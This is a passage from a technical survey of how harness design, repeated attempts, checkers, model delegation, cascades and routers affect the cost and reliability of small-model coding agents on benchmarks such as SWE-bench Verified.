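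Long histories are a problem on a workstation, where memory is limited. In the simplest harness, the history grows until it fills the context window, and then the run stops. Fan and colleagues compared this with several ways of shortening the history. Averaged over the four models, shortening raised the SWE-bench score by 36 points when the window held 32,000 tokens, but by less than 3 points at 128,000. At 32,000 tokens, deleting old tool output and then summarising the rest raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 9 to 21 per cent, and that of the largest model, with 550 billion parameters, from 6 to 56. Some versions let the models look up deleted output, but they hardly ever did so, and the option brought no gain.

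*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested models that a developer could realistically run locally, mainly Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stored at four bits per parameter. Lewis's harness keeps the four newest tool results in full. Once the estimated prompt fills half the context window, the harness trims older results to their beginning and end, shortening the oldest most. It also prompts the model to try something else when it repeats a failing command, and corrects a few predictable mistakes in commands. The trimming uses no extra tokens because no model writes summaries.

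Lewis gave this harness and a plain one the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with eight minutes per task:

| Context window | Plain history | Trimmed history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 solved | 72 solved |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 solved | 87 solved |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 solved | 101 solved |

In the smallest window, trimming recovered about half of what the model lost relative to the largest window. It made no difference in the largest window. The trimmed runs in the smallest window took about twice as many turns and about three and a half times as long, because they continued after the untrimmed runs had hit the limit. The same settings helped three other small models at 20,480 tokens. Devstral went from 22 to 53 solved, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25.

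Lewis tested the whole package at once, so the effect of trimming alone is unknown. Lewis also chose the settings while working with tasks from the same benchmarks, and ran each task only once per harness. But the main effect is too large to be chance, since the trimmed harness did better on 34 tasks and worse on 5. Qwen3.8 did worse here than Qwen3.6, the reverse of their order in Liu and Han's tests. This is probably because Qwen3.8 is slower, as it uses all its parameters for every token, and it had the same eight minutes.

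### Several attempts and a checker

A tool can run a cheap model several times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A small model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time and a large one that succeeds 60 per cent are 40 points apart on one attempt. With ten attempts each, their chances of at least one success are 89 per cent and almost 100 per cent. To use this gain, the tool needs a way to identify a successful attempt.

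A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer. In program verification, for example, a model can suggest a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every repetition. If a counter starts at zero and each repetition adds 2, then "the counter is even" is an invariant. Finding a useful invariant can take insight, but a verification program can check one mechanically, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) paired such checking with open-weight models running locally. The small model gpt-oss-20b solved 424 problems, seven fewer than a stronger model. Exact methods helped the weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the most. The much larger gpt-oss-120b kept its clearest lead on problems that needed invariants with powers and products of variables, which the weaker models could not produce at all, even with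 more attempts.

Most checkers are only partial, meaning that they sometimes accept a wrong answer. A test suite, for example, accepts any program that behaves correctly on the cases it covers. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so retrying raises the chance of getting an accepted answer without making that answer more trustworthy.

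| Chance of success per attempt | Sound checker | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 71% |
| 2% | 100% | 67% | 17% |

A checker that accepts some wrong answers does the most harm on hard tasks and with weak models, because wrong answers then greatly outnumber right ones. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) cites earlier research showing that these false acceptances limit accuracy, and that extra attempts can even lower it. That can happen if the tool picks the highest-scoring attempt, since a larger set of attempts is more likely to include a wrong answer that the checker scores as fully correct.

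Real attempts are also far from independent. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B attempted each repair task 16 times, and at least one attempt succeeded on 65.6 per cent of tasks. If attempts were independent, that figure would imply a success rate of only 6.5 per cent per attempt. The true rate must be far higher, because picking the attempt most like the others solved 47.6 per cent of tasks. The model solves some tasks nearly every time and others never, so extra attempts help only with the tasks in between.

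In the same study, choosing the best attempt proved hard. When an agent wrote its own tests to judge the attempts, the selected repairs solved 49.0 per cent, barely more than picking the most typical attempt. The best method, in which an agent studied the repository and wrote criteria for a good fix, reached 54.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests and criteria, and GPT-5 did the judging, so even this partial success depended on frontier models.

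In *SWE-World* (2026), a small model trained for the job, with 32 billion parameters, solved 55.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. It solved 68.2 per cent when it made eight attempts and a checker of the same size chose among them by predicting the results of the hidden tests. Two checkers from other projects reached about 59 per cent on the same attempts.

Agents write weak tests mainly because they miss cases. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared tests that agents wrote to reproduce a reported bug with the real tests. Of the agents' tests, 20.5 per cent reproduced the problem fully and 55.5 per cent left out some of the cases. Another 12.5 per cent did not reproduce the bug, and in the rest the agent couldn't work out how to run the project. A builder whose customers already have thorough tests is therefore much better placed to use a small model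 than one who needs the model to write them.

### Where no checker exists

Without a checker, the tool can only use the attempts themselves to choose an answer. It can take the most common one, which worked for the moves in the Towers of Hanoi. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested a version of voting for open-ended text that groups answers by meaning and returns one from the largest group. Neither this nor the other selection methods did better than taking a single answer, because the answers differed too little for the choice to matter.

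In bug finding, some of a model's conclusions are easier to check than others. If the model claims that code has a flaw and supplies an input that should trigger it, a tool can test the claim by running the code. For the `search` function, the tool could run the code with `x' OR '1'='1` and see whether it returns the whole table. This check is nearly sound, and with it a small model can be useful even if many of its suggestions are wrong. But no single run can confirm that code is safe. When a tool dismisses a warning or reports nothing about a function, usually only a formal proof could check that decision, and few projects have one. More attempts by a small model can therefore cut false alarms much more reliably than they can show that it has missed no bugs.

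Asking the same model to review its own findings is a poor substitute, as the outside run of AISLE's scanner showed. Agents on other long tasks have the same limit. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that the remaining room for improvement was in choosing among attempts rather than in producing better ones.

### Handing work to a small model

The remaining option is to combine a small model with a large one. The usual plan is for the large model to read the project and specify the work, the small one to write the code, and the large one to review it. This should save money because the small model's tokens cost little.

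Jain tested the plan in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5 in charge, working in Claude Code. The first suite had five TypeScript coding tasks with hidden tests. Opus either wrote the code itself, handed each task whole to a compressed Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, or delegated to Qwen with the option of splitting the task into several packages. Jain ran each task three times under each arrangement. Opus split the task in only 5 of the 15 runs where it had that option.

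The second suite had 15 small made-up projects, again run three times each, but with stricter rules. The small model got one attempt of at most two minutes and had to return a single JSON object without changing the functions' interfaces. Opus inspected the code before applying it. Jain ran this suite with two small models, Nemotron Cascade 2 and a four-bit version of the same Qwen3-Coder.

| Suite and arrangement | Passed hidden tests | Frontier cost per success |
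|---|---|---|
| First: Opus alone | 15 of 15 | $0.14 |
| First: one package | 12 of 15 | $0.21 |
| First: one or more packages | 14 of 15 | $0.20 |
| Second: Opus alone | 45 of 45 | $0.15 |
| Second: Nemotron Cascade 2 | 12 of 45 | $1.31 |
| Second: Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 45 | no successes |

The costs are based on list prices for Opus's tokens and include failed runs, but not the cost of running the small model. Delegation increased spending on the frontier model in every arrangement. In the second suite, a session with Nemotron cost more than twice as much as one with Opus alone, before allowing for the failures. Opus still had to read the project, write the instructions, inspect the code and deal with rejections, and the coding was cheap on tasks this small. In an earlier trial, Opus accepted the small model's code and it passed, but the run cost $0.19 instead of $0.13 and took 126 seconds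 instead of 27.

The scores in the second suite are a weaker measure of the small models' coding ability than they appear to be. None of Qwen's code was applied to a project. The automatic rules rejected 39 of its 45 answers, 13 for invalid JSON and 26 for changes to a function's parameters. Opus rejected five more, and one job was cancelled. Most of the parameter changes were harmless. The unfinished functions had parameter names such as `_entries`, where the underscore marks a parameter that the code doesn't use yet, and the small models removed the underscore when they used the parameter.

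This change alone accounts for the 36 rejected answers described earlier. Of these, 19 passed the hidden tests, 12 from Qwen and 7 from Nemotron. Without the rule, Nemotron could have had at most 19 successes out of 45 and Qwen at most 12, even if Opus had approved all 19 answers. The checker's error hid much of what the small models could do, but both would still have been far behind Opus alone, so it doesn't explain most of the gap.

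A few details make the comparison less exact. A subscription limit stopped 16 sessions before they began, and Jain replaced them, contrary to the written plan. Counting the stopped sessions as failures gives 37 successes out of 45 for Opus alone and 8 for Nemotron. One of Nemotron's 12 successes came after Opus had rewritten the code. All of Nemotron's successes were on five of the 15 projects, which suggests that repeating the other ten would have achieved little. The small models had no chance to correct a rejected answer. Jain suggests showing them the error message and allowing one correction, but has not tried it.

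### What a larger model can usefully supply

Giving the smaller model smaller pieces of a task seems to work better. *SWE-Edit* (2026) keeps GPT-5 in charge of a repair and uses two helpers running on the cheaper GPT-5-mini only to view and edit files. It reports a higher success rate on SWE-bench Verified than a single agent, at a lower cost. Jain also cites Scrouting, a system in which a small model searches the repository and frontier models write the fix. It solved 159 of 266 tasks, against 158 for the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved task. Searching suits a small model because a missed file does limited harm if the larger model can look again, whereas wrong code may end the attempt.

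Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* reverses the roles. The cheaper model does the work and calls a more capable one for guidance when it gets stuck. The adviser never calls tools or writes output for the user, so it uses few tokens. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet with Opus as adviser scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on a multilingual version of SWE-bench and cost 11.9 per cent less per task. The gain is small enough to be partly chance, and Sonnet is far too large for a workstation, if Nikolić's estimate is right. A weaker model may also be worse at detecting when it needs help. In the tests of small agents, some stopped early with a wrong fix, which suggests that a weaker model often won't request help.

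Li, Jin and colleagues studied which information most helps agents with repair tasks. They took five kinds from the real solutions: tests that reproduce the bug, the functions that run on the way to the bug, the calls that the fix uses, the places to edit, and the existing tests that must keep passing. Agents that received all five solved at least 97 per cent of tasks. The tests that reproduce the bug helped most and the existing tests least.

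These hints were perfect, and no tool would have them. In a second experiment on samples of 100 tasks, a stronger model worked out each kind of information and passed it to a weaker one, which made the repair. For SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5 supplied the information and GPT-4o wrote the fix. The reproducing tests again helped most, and with them the pair did better than the stronger model alone. When the weaker model had to supply its own information first, it gained at most 4 per cent, so the improvement came from the stronger model's information, not from dividing the work into stages.

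A reproducing test is useful to a small model because it specifies exactly what the fix must do and can check each attempt without another call to the larger model. Li, Jin and colleagues used no model known to fit on a workstation, so it is uncertain how much a small one would gain. But a builder limited to a few frontier calls per task should probably use them to get a test before a plan or a review.

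## Reliability and the choice of model

A model's capability is the range of tasks it can solve at all, and its reliability is how consistently it solves them when rerun with nothing changed. Published scores usually come from one attempt per task, which can't measure reliability. A tool that checks every code change needs a reliable model because it has to succeed repeatedly on the same kinds of task.

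Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as given earlier, and pass^k is p^k.

Suppose two models each fix 60 per cent of bugs on a single attempt. Model A fixes the same 60 bugs out of 100 every time and never fixes the others, while model B has a 60 per cent chance of fixing each bug on every attempt.

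| | One attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 94% | 22% | 99.9% | 2% |

Model B is the better choice if a good checker is available, because eight attempts almost always include a correct fix for the checker to identify. Otherwise, model A is better, because its users can learn which bugs not to give it.

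Real models fall between A and B. In 2024, the customer-service benchmark tau-bench drew attention to the difference. As Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, recount, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of its retail tasks on one attempt but only 25 per cent on eight attempts in a row. Independent attempts would have given 2 per cent, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks nearly every time. (The paper labels the 25 per cent pass@8, although by its own definitions it is pass^8. It's worth checking which one a published score means.)

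Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed a larger set of repeated runs, in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks in everyday and professional software three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5 per cent succeeded every time (pass^3), 65 per cent failed every time and 22.5 per cent had mixed results. The average success rate per attempt works out at about 24 per cent, and 35 per cent of pairs succeeded at least once (pass@3). Nearly two-thirds of the pairs that succeeded at least once also failed at least once.

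Lee argues that many of these failures call for better control of a run rather than a better model. Successful runs of a task tend to use similar tools. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest from those tools were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. But choosing which runs to restart requires a record of the tools other models used when they succeeded on the same task, which a builder won't have for a new task.

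### Are stronger models more consistent?

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They report that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They attribute this to larger models being able to solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs differ more. Because the models' sizes are unknown, the study really compares price tiers.

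Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*. They gave models 90 recorded failures of cloud applications built from many small services, and the models had to search logs and measurements and name the component that caused each failure. OpenAI's cheaper-tier GPT-6 Luna and its stronger GPT-6.1 Sol each attempted every case three times in each of two agent harnesses. Going from Luna to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36 per cent to 7–8 per cent. Sol therefore solved roughly four fifths of the cases in all three runs, and Luna roughly half.

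Luna's inconsistency also makes a score from a single pass unreliable. In the Codex harness, its three passes over the same 90 cases scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent. Setting Luna's reasoning effort to the maximum raised its score by only about three points, so extra reasoning was not a substitute for a stronger model.

Consistent failure could explain much of the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the model's runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. A model that fails all five runs on every task therefore scores 1, the same as a model that succeeds in all of them, while a model that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task scores only 0.36.

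The formula does this by design, because the researchers wanted a measure that ignores capability. They also value predictable failure, since a team can work around a fixed set of tasks that always fail. Still, a builder comparing two model tiers could easily mistake a weak model's consistent failure for dependability.

Khanal and colleagues show such a floor in ten open-weight models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. They ran each model three times on each of 396 tasks. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 4.9 per cent of attempts. Its success rates varied only about a quarter as much among these tasks as among shorter ones, because nearly all the rates were close to zero. For the four strongest models, the variation was more than twice as large among the longer tasks as among the shorter ones.

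Luna solved about 85 per cent of the failure-diagnosis cases at least once, so it rarely failed a case on every run, and the stronger model was much more consistent on these cases. The 15 models in the other study include cheap ones from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which probably failed many of the harder tasks every time. But consistent failure may not be the whole explanation, because the overall consistency score also counts whether runs take similar steps and cost similar amounts. A model that uses only a few approaches could do well on both. For choosing a model, pass^k is the safer measure because failing consistently does not raise it.

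Reliability on short tasks is also a poor guide to reliability on long ones. In Khanal and colleagues' study, Qwen3 30B succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts at tasks of up to five minutes, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model succeeded in 74 per cent. On tasks of two hours or more, Qwen3 30B succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts and Mistral's model in 56 per cent. A builder who chose between these two small models using a benchmark of short tasks could easily pick the wrong one for long tasks.

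### What a failure costs

To compare a cheap, less accurate model with an expensive, more accurate one, a builder can put both in dollars:

expected cost per task = c + (1 − s) × u × L

Here c is the price of an attempt, s the success rate, u the share of failures that nobody detects, and L the average loss from an undetected failure. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a similar sum that also puts a price on waiting time and on declining to answer. The more expensive model is the better choice once L exceeds

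(difference in price) / (u × difference in success rate).

On ICALL-BENCH, the test of indirect calls in compiled programs, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash cost $0.24 per binary and passed 46 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 cost $12.27 and passed 81 per cent. Without a checker, every failure goes undetected (u = 1), so the break-even loss per failure is $12.03 / 0.35, or about $34. Even if the cheaper model were free, the break-even loss would rise only to about $35.

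Other tasks give much lower thresholds. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) tested Luna and Sol on 23 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The table compares that result with those from ICALL-BENCH and two of Bi and colleagues' set-ups, again with no checker.

| Task | Cheaper choice | More expensive choice | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect calls in a binary | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash: $0.24, 46% | Claude Opus 5: $12.27, 81% | $34 |
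| Command-line work | GPT-6 Luna: $0.39, 9% | GPT-6.1 Sol: $1.17, 54% | $1.70 |
| Diagnosing a service failure | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $0.05, 86% | GPT-6.1 Sol, extra reasoning: $0.26, 89% | about $6 |

The last row reflects a difference of three cases in 90, which could be chance. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that businesses should usually run the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than tokens. They tested 2025 models on maths problems, where reasoning models were worth their price once an error cost more than a cent. Their advice fits the command-line tasks well, but it is less clearly right for whole binaries, where the larger model costs $12 more per attempt.

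If a checker catches nine failures in ten, u falls to 0.1 and the ICALL-BENCH break-even rises tenfold, to about $344, before counting the cost of redoing the answers the checker rejects. If each rejected answer costs $20 to redo, the break-even falls to about $164. If each costs more than about $38, Opus 5 is cheaper whatever an undetected failure costs, because so many of the cheaper model's answers need redoing. A checker therefore strengthens the case for a cheap model mainly when redoing rejected answers is also cheap, as when the tool simply tries again.

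Practitioners have no such checker for indirect calls. Yao and colleagues reported single runs because a practitioner has no true answers to use in choosing the best of several runs. Cost per correct answer can mislead for the same reason. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash costs about $0.52 per correct binary and Opus 5 about $15, but the lower cost is useful only to someone who can tell which 46 per cent of Flash's results are correct.

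The loss L is usually the hardest number to find. One way to estimate it is to multiply the cost of a serious incident by the chance that an error leads to one. Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis. They multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which gives about $333. If a wrong list of call targets led to a $50,000 incident once in 500 times, L would be $100. Opus 5 would then be worth paying for if a builder had no checker, but not if the builder had a good, cheap one.

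The threshold is much lower for sorting warnings, because nobody normally looks again at a dismissed warning. In the ZeroFalse tests described earlier, gpt-oss-20b dismissed five real vulnerabilities among 58 warnings, while GPT-5 dismissed none. If the frontier model cost 12 cents more per warning, it would be worth the extra money once a missed vulnerability cost more than about $1.40. The sample is small, but the frontier model would still be the better choice for security work if the true threshold were 50 times higher.

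The formula treats two models with the same success rate as equal, so reliability affects the result only through u. Erratic failures are easier to detect than consistent ones. If a model is right on some runs and wrong on others, its answers must differ, and a tool can detect that without knowing which answer is right. Three runs of Luna would cost a few cents at most and would reveal all of the 32–36 per cent of cases with mixed results, which the tool could then send to Sol. The undetected errors would be those where Luna gave the same wrong answer three times. A model that fails consistently may therefore be more dangerous in an unattended tool with no checker.

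### Cascades and routers

Sending only the difficult cases to a larger model is a cascade, in which a cheap model runs first and a stronger one takes over if the result looks wrong. A router instead chooses a model before the work starts. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of coding agents, found two that use a single model throughout and ten that use several, mainly to save money. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover switch models when an attempt fails.

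With a perfect checker, a cascade costs c₁ + (1 − s₁)c₂ per task, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per task of the cheap and strong models and s₁ is the cheap model's success rate. It costs less than using the strong model alone whenever c₁ is less than s₁c₂. At ICALL-BENCH prices, the cascade would cost $6.87 per binary, a little over half the cost of using Opus 5 every time.

The success rate of a cascade depends on whether the two models fail on the same tasks. If their failures were independent, the pair would solve 90 per cent of binaries. If Opus 5 solves everything the cheaper model solves, the pair solves 81 per cent, the same as Opus 5 alone. Opus 5 then solves only 65 per cent of the binaries that reach it, because the cheaper model has already solved the easier ones.

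Repair tasks are close to the second case. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for many models on three repair benchmarks and measured the share of a weaker model's solved tasks that a stronger model also solved. This share was 94 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 91 per cent on a multilingual version and 77 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. It was still 90 to 93 per cent when the comparison covered only frontier models from different companies. None of the learned routers replayed on these results solved more tasks than always choosing the strongest model, beyond what chance would explain. Routing can therefore save money on such tasks but has little room to raise accuracy.

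#### A small model first

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a cascade with a small model. They ran 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, then used the recorded runs to simulate a cascade from GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) to GLM-4.7 (355 billion). Alone, the small model solved 62 per cent of the easy tasks against 77 for the large one, 36 per cent of the medium tasks against 68, and 2 per cent of the hard tasks against 36.

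| | Large model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| Computing cost, all tasks | 2,585 GPU-hours | 2,160 GPU-hours |
| Computing cost, easy tasks | 821 GPU-hours | 546 GPU-hours |
| Average time per task | 41.6 minutes | 84.5 minutes |

The cascade saved 16.4 per cent of the computing cost overall and 33.5 per cent on the easy tasks. The small rise in tasks solved may be due to chance, since each model ran only once per task. Zhou and colleagues left their most accurate small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, out of the cascade. It solved 61.2 per cent of the benchmark but took many more turns per task, which made a first attempt with it too expensive.

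They attribute the result to a simple rule of handing the task to the large model if the small one runs out of time. But the simulation also handed over any task whose fix failed the benchmark's hidden tests, which a deployed tool wouldn't have. The saving was largest when the small model had two hours, the maximum for any run, which suggests that most of the saving came from the tests and little from the time limit. Liu and Han's repair agents seldom ran out of time when they failed, so a time limit alone would let most wrong fixes through.

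A perfect router, which always knew how hard each task was, would have saved 17.9 per cent, barely more than the cascade did. Predicting difficulty therefore adds little here, though the comparison assumes the same hidden tests in both cases.

#### Deciding without the answers

A tool without tests can use signs from the run itself to choose a model. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, note that of two similar bug reports, one may need a typo fixed and the other changes to several modules, so the text of a report often doesn't show which model the task needs. Their system lets the cheap model explore for three turns, and a predictor built on a 7-billion-parameter model then uses the record of those turns to estimate how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If the estimate is too low, the strong model starts the task from the beginning.

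They prove that an ideal router never does worse with this extra information. A trained router still could, so their test on SWE-bench Verified matters more. They score a router 0 if it does no better than splitting tasks at random, and 1 if it matches the strong model's success at the cheap model's price. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, the system scored 0.78, about 0.15 higher than a version that read only the bug report. At some settings it solved slightly more tasks than Gemini alone, but those settings were picked after seeing the results, which favors the system.

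A cascade can also rely on the first model's stated confidence. Zellinger and Thomson found on their maths problems that a single large model usually beat such a cascade when each error cost 10 cents or more. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B. That model performed poorly alone, but its confidence was a good enough guide to its errors that the cascade came out ahead for errors costing up to $10,000. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence generally matches accuracy better in larger models. Small models therefore seem less suited to the first stage of a cascade when no checker exists, because the first model's confidence needs to show when its answer is likely to be wrong.

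#### Dividing a task instead of choosing a model for it

Splitting a task between models may work better than sending the whole task to one. In Scrouting, the system described earlier, a small model searches the project and writes a short report for a stronger one. Ordinary software removes any bug reproduction that doesn't work from the report. NS and colleagues also built a router to choose among four stronger models, but always using the cheapest of the four, with the same report, did just as well, so the system's saving came from the report rather than the routing.

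Arya and Jain let a strong model delegate parts of a task to a cheaper one as it works, based on measurements of both. They first record each model doing sample tasks alone. Another model then sorts the recorded work into recurring kinds and grades each model on each kind. A formula compares the savings from delegation with the loss of quality, including the worst loss seen. When building web applications, for example, the cheaper model matched the stronger one on page layout at 91 per cent lower cost, so the strong model was instructed to delegate that work. The cheaper model trailed by about two points out of ten on server logic, so at a middle setting the strong model decided case by case whether to delegate it.

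| | Web applications: score | Cost | Command-line tasks: passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 70.2 | $0.83 | 54.3% | $1.17 |
| Cheaper model alone | 46.9 | $0.20 | 8.7% | $0.39 |
| Best choice of model per task, in hindsight | 71.0 | $0.79 | 58.7% | $0.84 |
| Strong model delegating as it sees fit | 75.6 | $0.59 | 54.3% | $1.07 |
| Strong model delegating by the measurements | 78.5 | $0.67 | 60.9% | $1.19 |

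(The models were GLM 5.2 and MiniMax M3 for the web applications, and Sol and Luna for the command-line tasks.)

The third row shows that choosing one model per task gains little. Even with perfect hindsight, it added less than a percentage point on the web applications. Delegation did better there, and most of its gain needed no measurements. On the command-line tasks, the difference between 54.3 and 60.9 per cent is three attempts out of 46, which could easily be chance.

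Delegation raised costs in Jain's experiments, but those tasks were tiny, and building an entire application leaves much more work to delegate. However, none of the worker models here clearly fits on a workstation, and much of the saving from delegation would be lost if a small model broke the required format.

### Privacy, speed and retirement

A cascade that ends in a paid API sends code to an outside provider for every task the small model fails, which would be more than half of tasks at ICALL-BENCH success rates. If a customer's contract forbids this, the last stage has to be an open-weight model on the builder's own servers or a person. Tuning a router usually requires recordings of past work, but Arya and Jain's method reads one recording at a time, so a team that isn't allowed to keep customers' data can still use it.

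Cheaper models can be slower. On ICALL-BENCH, Opus 5 took 33 minutes per binary on average, compared with 41 for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, 94 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 111 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Luna needed 330 turns, while Opus 5 needed 93. If a developer who costs $1 a minute has to wait for the result, the break-even loss between DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Opus 5 falls from $34 to about $11.50. The difference hardly matters for an overnight scan, because nobody is waiting. The cascade of the two GLM models doubled the average time per task, which also matters mainly when someone is waiting.

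A hosted model can also become unavailable. Khanal and colleagues planned to include two Llama 4 models through a single host, but the host returned errors throughout the run while still listing the models in its catalogue. Three free services used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15 per cent. The researchers replaced all five with paid services, mostly ones with several hosts to fall back on.

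When a company retires an API model, the builder has to measure success rates, repeat runs and routing thresholds again for the replacement, on the company's timetable. A builder who downloads a model's weights can keep using the exact version that passed the tests for as long as the hardware lasts. The drawback of keeping it is that a newer model of the same size can be much better, as Qwen3.8-27B was on DeepSWE.

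## Showing that the tool, and not the model, earns the result

A better model can raise a tool's score even if the tool hasn't changed. Suppose a team reports that version 2 of its bug finder, running on a newer model, finds twice as many bugs as version 1. Both the tool and the model changed, so we can't tell from the scores which change mattered. The same problem arises when a new tool running on a new model beats the published score of an older tool that ran on an older model.

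AutoVerus, a multi-agent system that writes correctness proofs for Rust programs, shows how much a result can depend on the model. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) report in *What Survives the Next Model?* that AutoVerus set the state of the art when it appeared in October 2025. On a harder benchmark released two months later, it solved 20 per cent of the problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81 per cent from a single plain prompt.

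Salsabil and colleagues then checked how common this is. They took 35 techniques built on language models from the 2026 edition of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. For each technique, they had a model write a single prompt from the text of the paper and a few examples, then sent the prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no tools and no second attempt. These prompts beat between 13 and 22 of the 35 techniques (37 to 63 per cent). They beat techniques for writing or repairing code most often, and techniques that gave the model information it would otherwise lack less often.

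The test had a budget of $15 per paper, so 20 of the 35 comparisons used only a sample of the original test data. It also left out 19 papers with very large inputs, where a tool that selects what the model reads is probably most useful. Finally, it compared an older model using the technique with a newer model without it, so a technique that lost might still improve the newer model.

### Four scores instead of two

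To separate the tool from the model, a builder can run the same model with and without the tool. Doing this with two models of different strength also shows whether the tool's value depends on the model. Here is an invented example in which both models attempt the same tasks:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Frontier model | 88% | 90% | 2 points |

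If the test is large enough to rule out chance, the first row shows that the tool helps the small model, since nothing else in that row changed. The second row is weak evidence that the tool helps the frontier model, because a gain of 2 points could easily be noise. For a customer who already pays for the frontier model, only the second row is relevant.

The table doesn't support the claim that the tool lets a small model replace a frontier one, because the small model with the tool is still 28 points behind the frontier model alone. The builder also can't advertise the 90 per cent as the tool's result, because the frontier model gets 88 per cent without it.

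How much the tool contributed to the 50 points between the lowest and highest scores depends on the order of the changes. If the builder adds the tool first and then upgrades the model, the tool adds 20 points and the model 30. In the opposite order, the model adds 48 points and the tool 2. Reporting all four scores, for each model with and without the tool, avoids having to choose an order.

The two gains are also hard to compare in points, because the small model had 60 points of room to improve and the frontier model only 12. The tool removed a third of the small model's errors and a sixth of the frontier model's, so it helped the small model more on this measure too. But if the frontier model had reached 92 per cent with the tool, the tool would have removed a third of each model's errors, while the gains would have been 20 points and 4. A builder who looked only at points would then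 have concluded that the tool was becoming obsolete.

### Floors and ceilings

A gain of 2 points from 88 per cent may mean that the frontier model no longer needs the tool, or it may reflect a ceiling effect. Benchmarks contain broken tasks, so the room for improvement is often smaller than it seems. If 6 of every 100 tasks in the example were impossible to pass, the frontier model could have gained at most 6 points, of which the tool added 2. The small model could have gained at most 54, of which the tool added 20. The tool would then have solved about a third of the remaining solvable tasks for both models.

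Individual tasks can also be at the floor or the ceiling. In the first runs of Liu and Han's 45 hardest repair tasks, every combination of model and harness failed the same eight tasks and solved the same four, so those 12 tasks can't help rank the models or the harnesses.

Retrying only the tasks that the model failed, this time with the tool, avoids a ceiling effect but creates a false gain. Suppose a model fails half of its tasks, and 13 per cent of all outcomes change on a rerun, with equal numbers changing in each direction. It will then pass about 13 per cent of its earlier failures on a rerun without the tool. Builders should instead choose hard tasks by another measure, such as how long a person would need or how other models did.

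Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, ran this kind of comparison across a range of model sizes, and fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before seeing the main results. Each model received a bug report and had to name the functions that needed changing. It could always list files, read them and search their text, and with the tools it could also search the code by meaning and follow a map of which functions call which. An attempt succeeded if the model's first ten answers included every function changed by the real fix. The table gives the averages for the Qwen3 family over 500 tasks, with five runs each and reasoning switched off.

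| Model | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.7% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9% | 31.4% |

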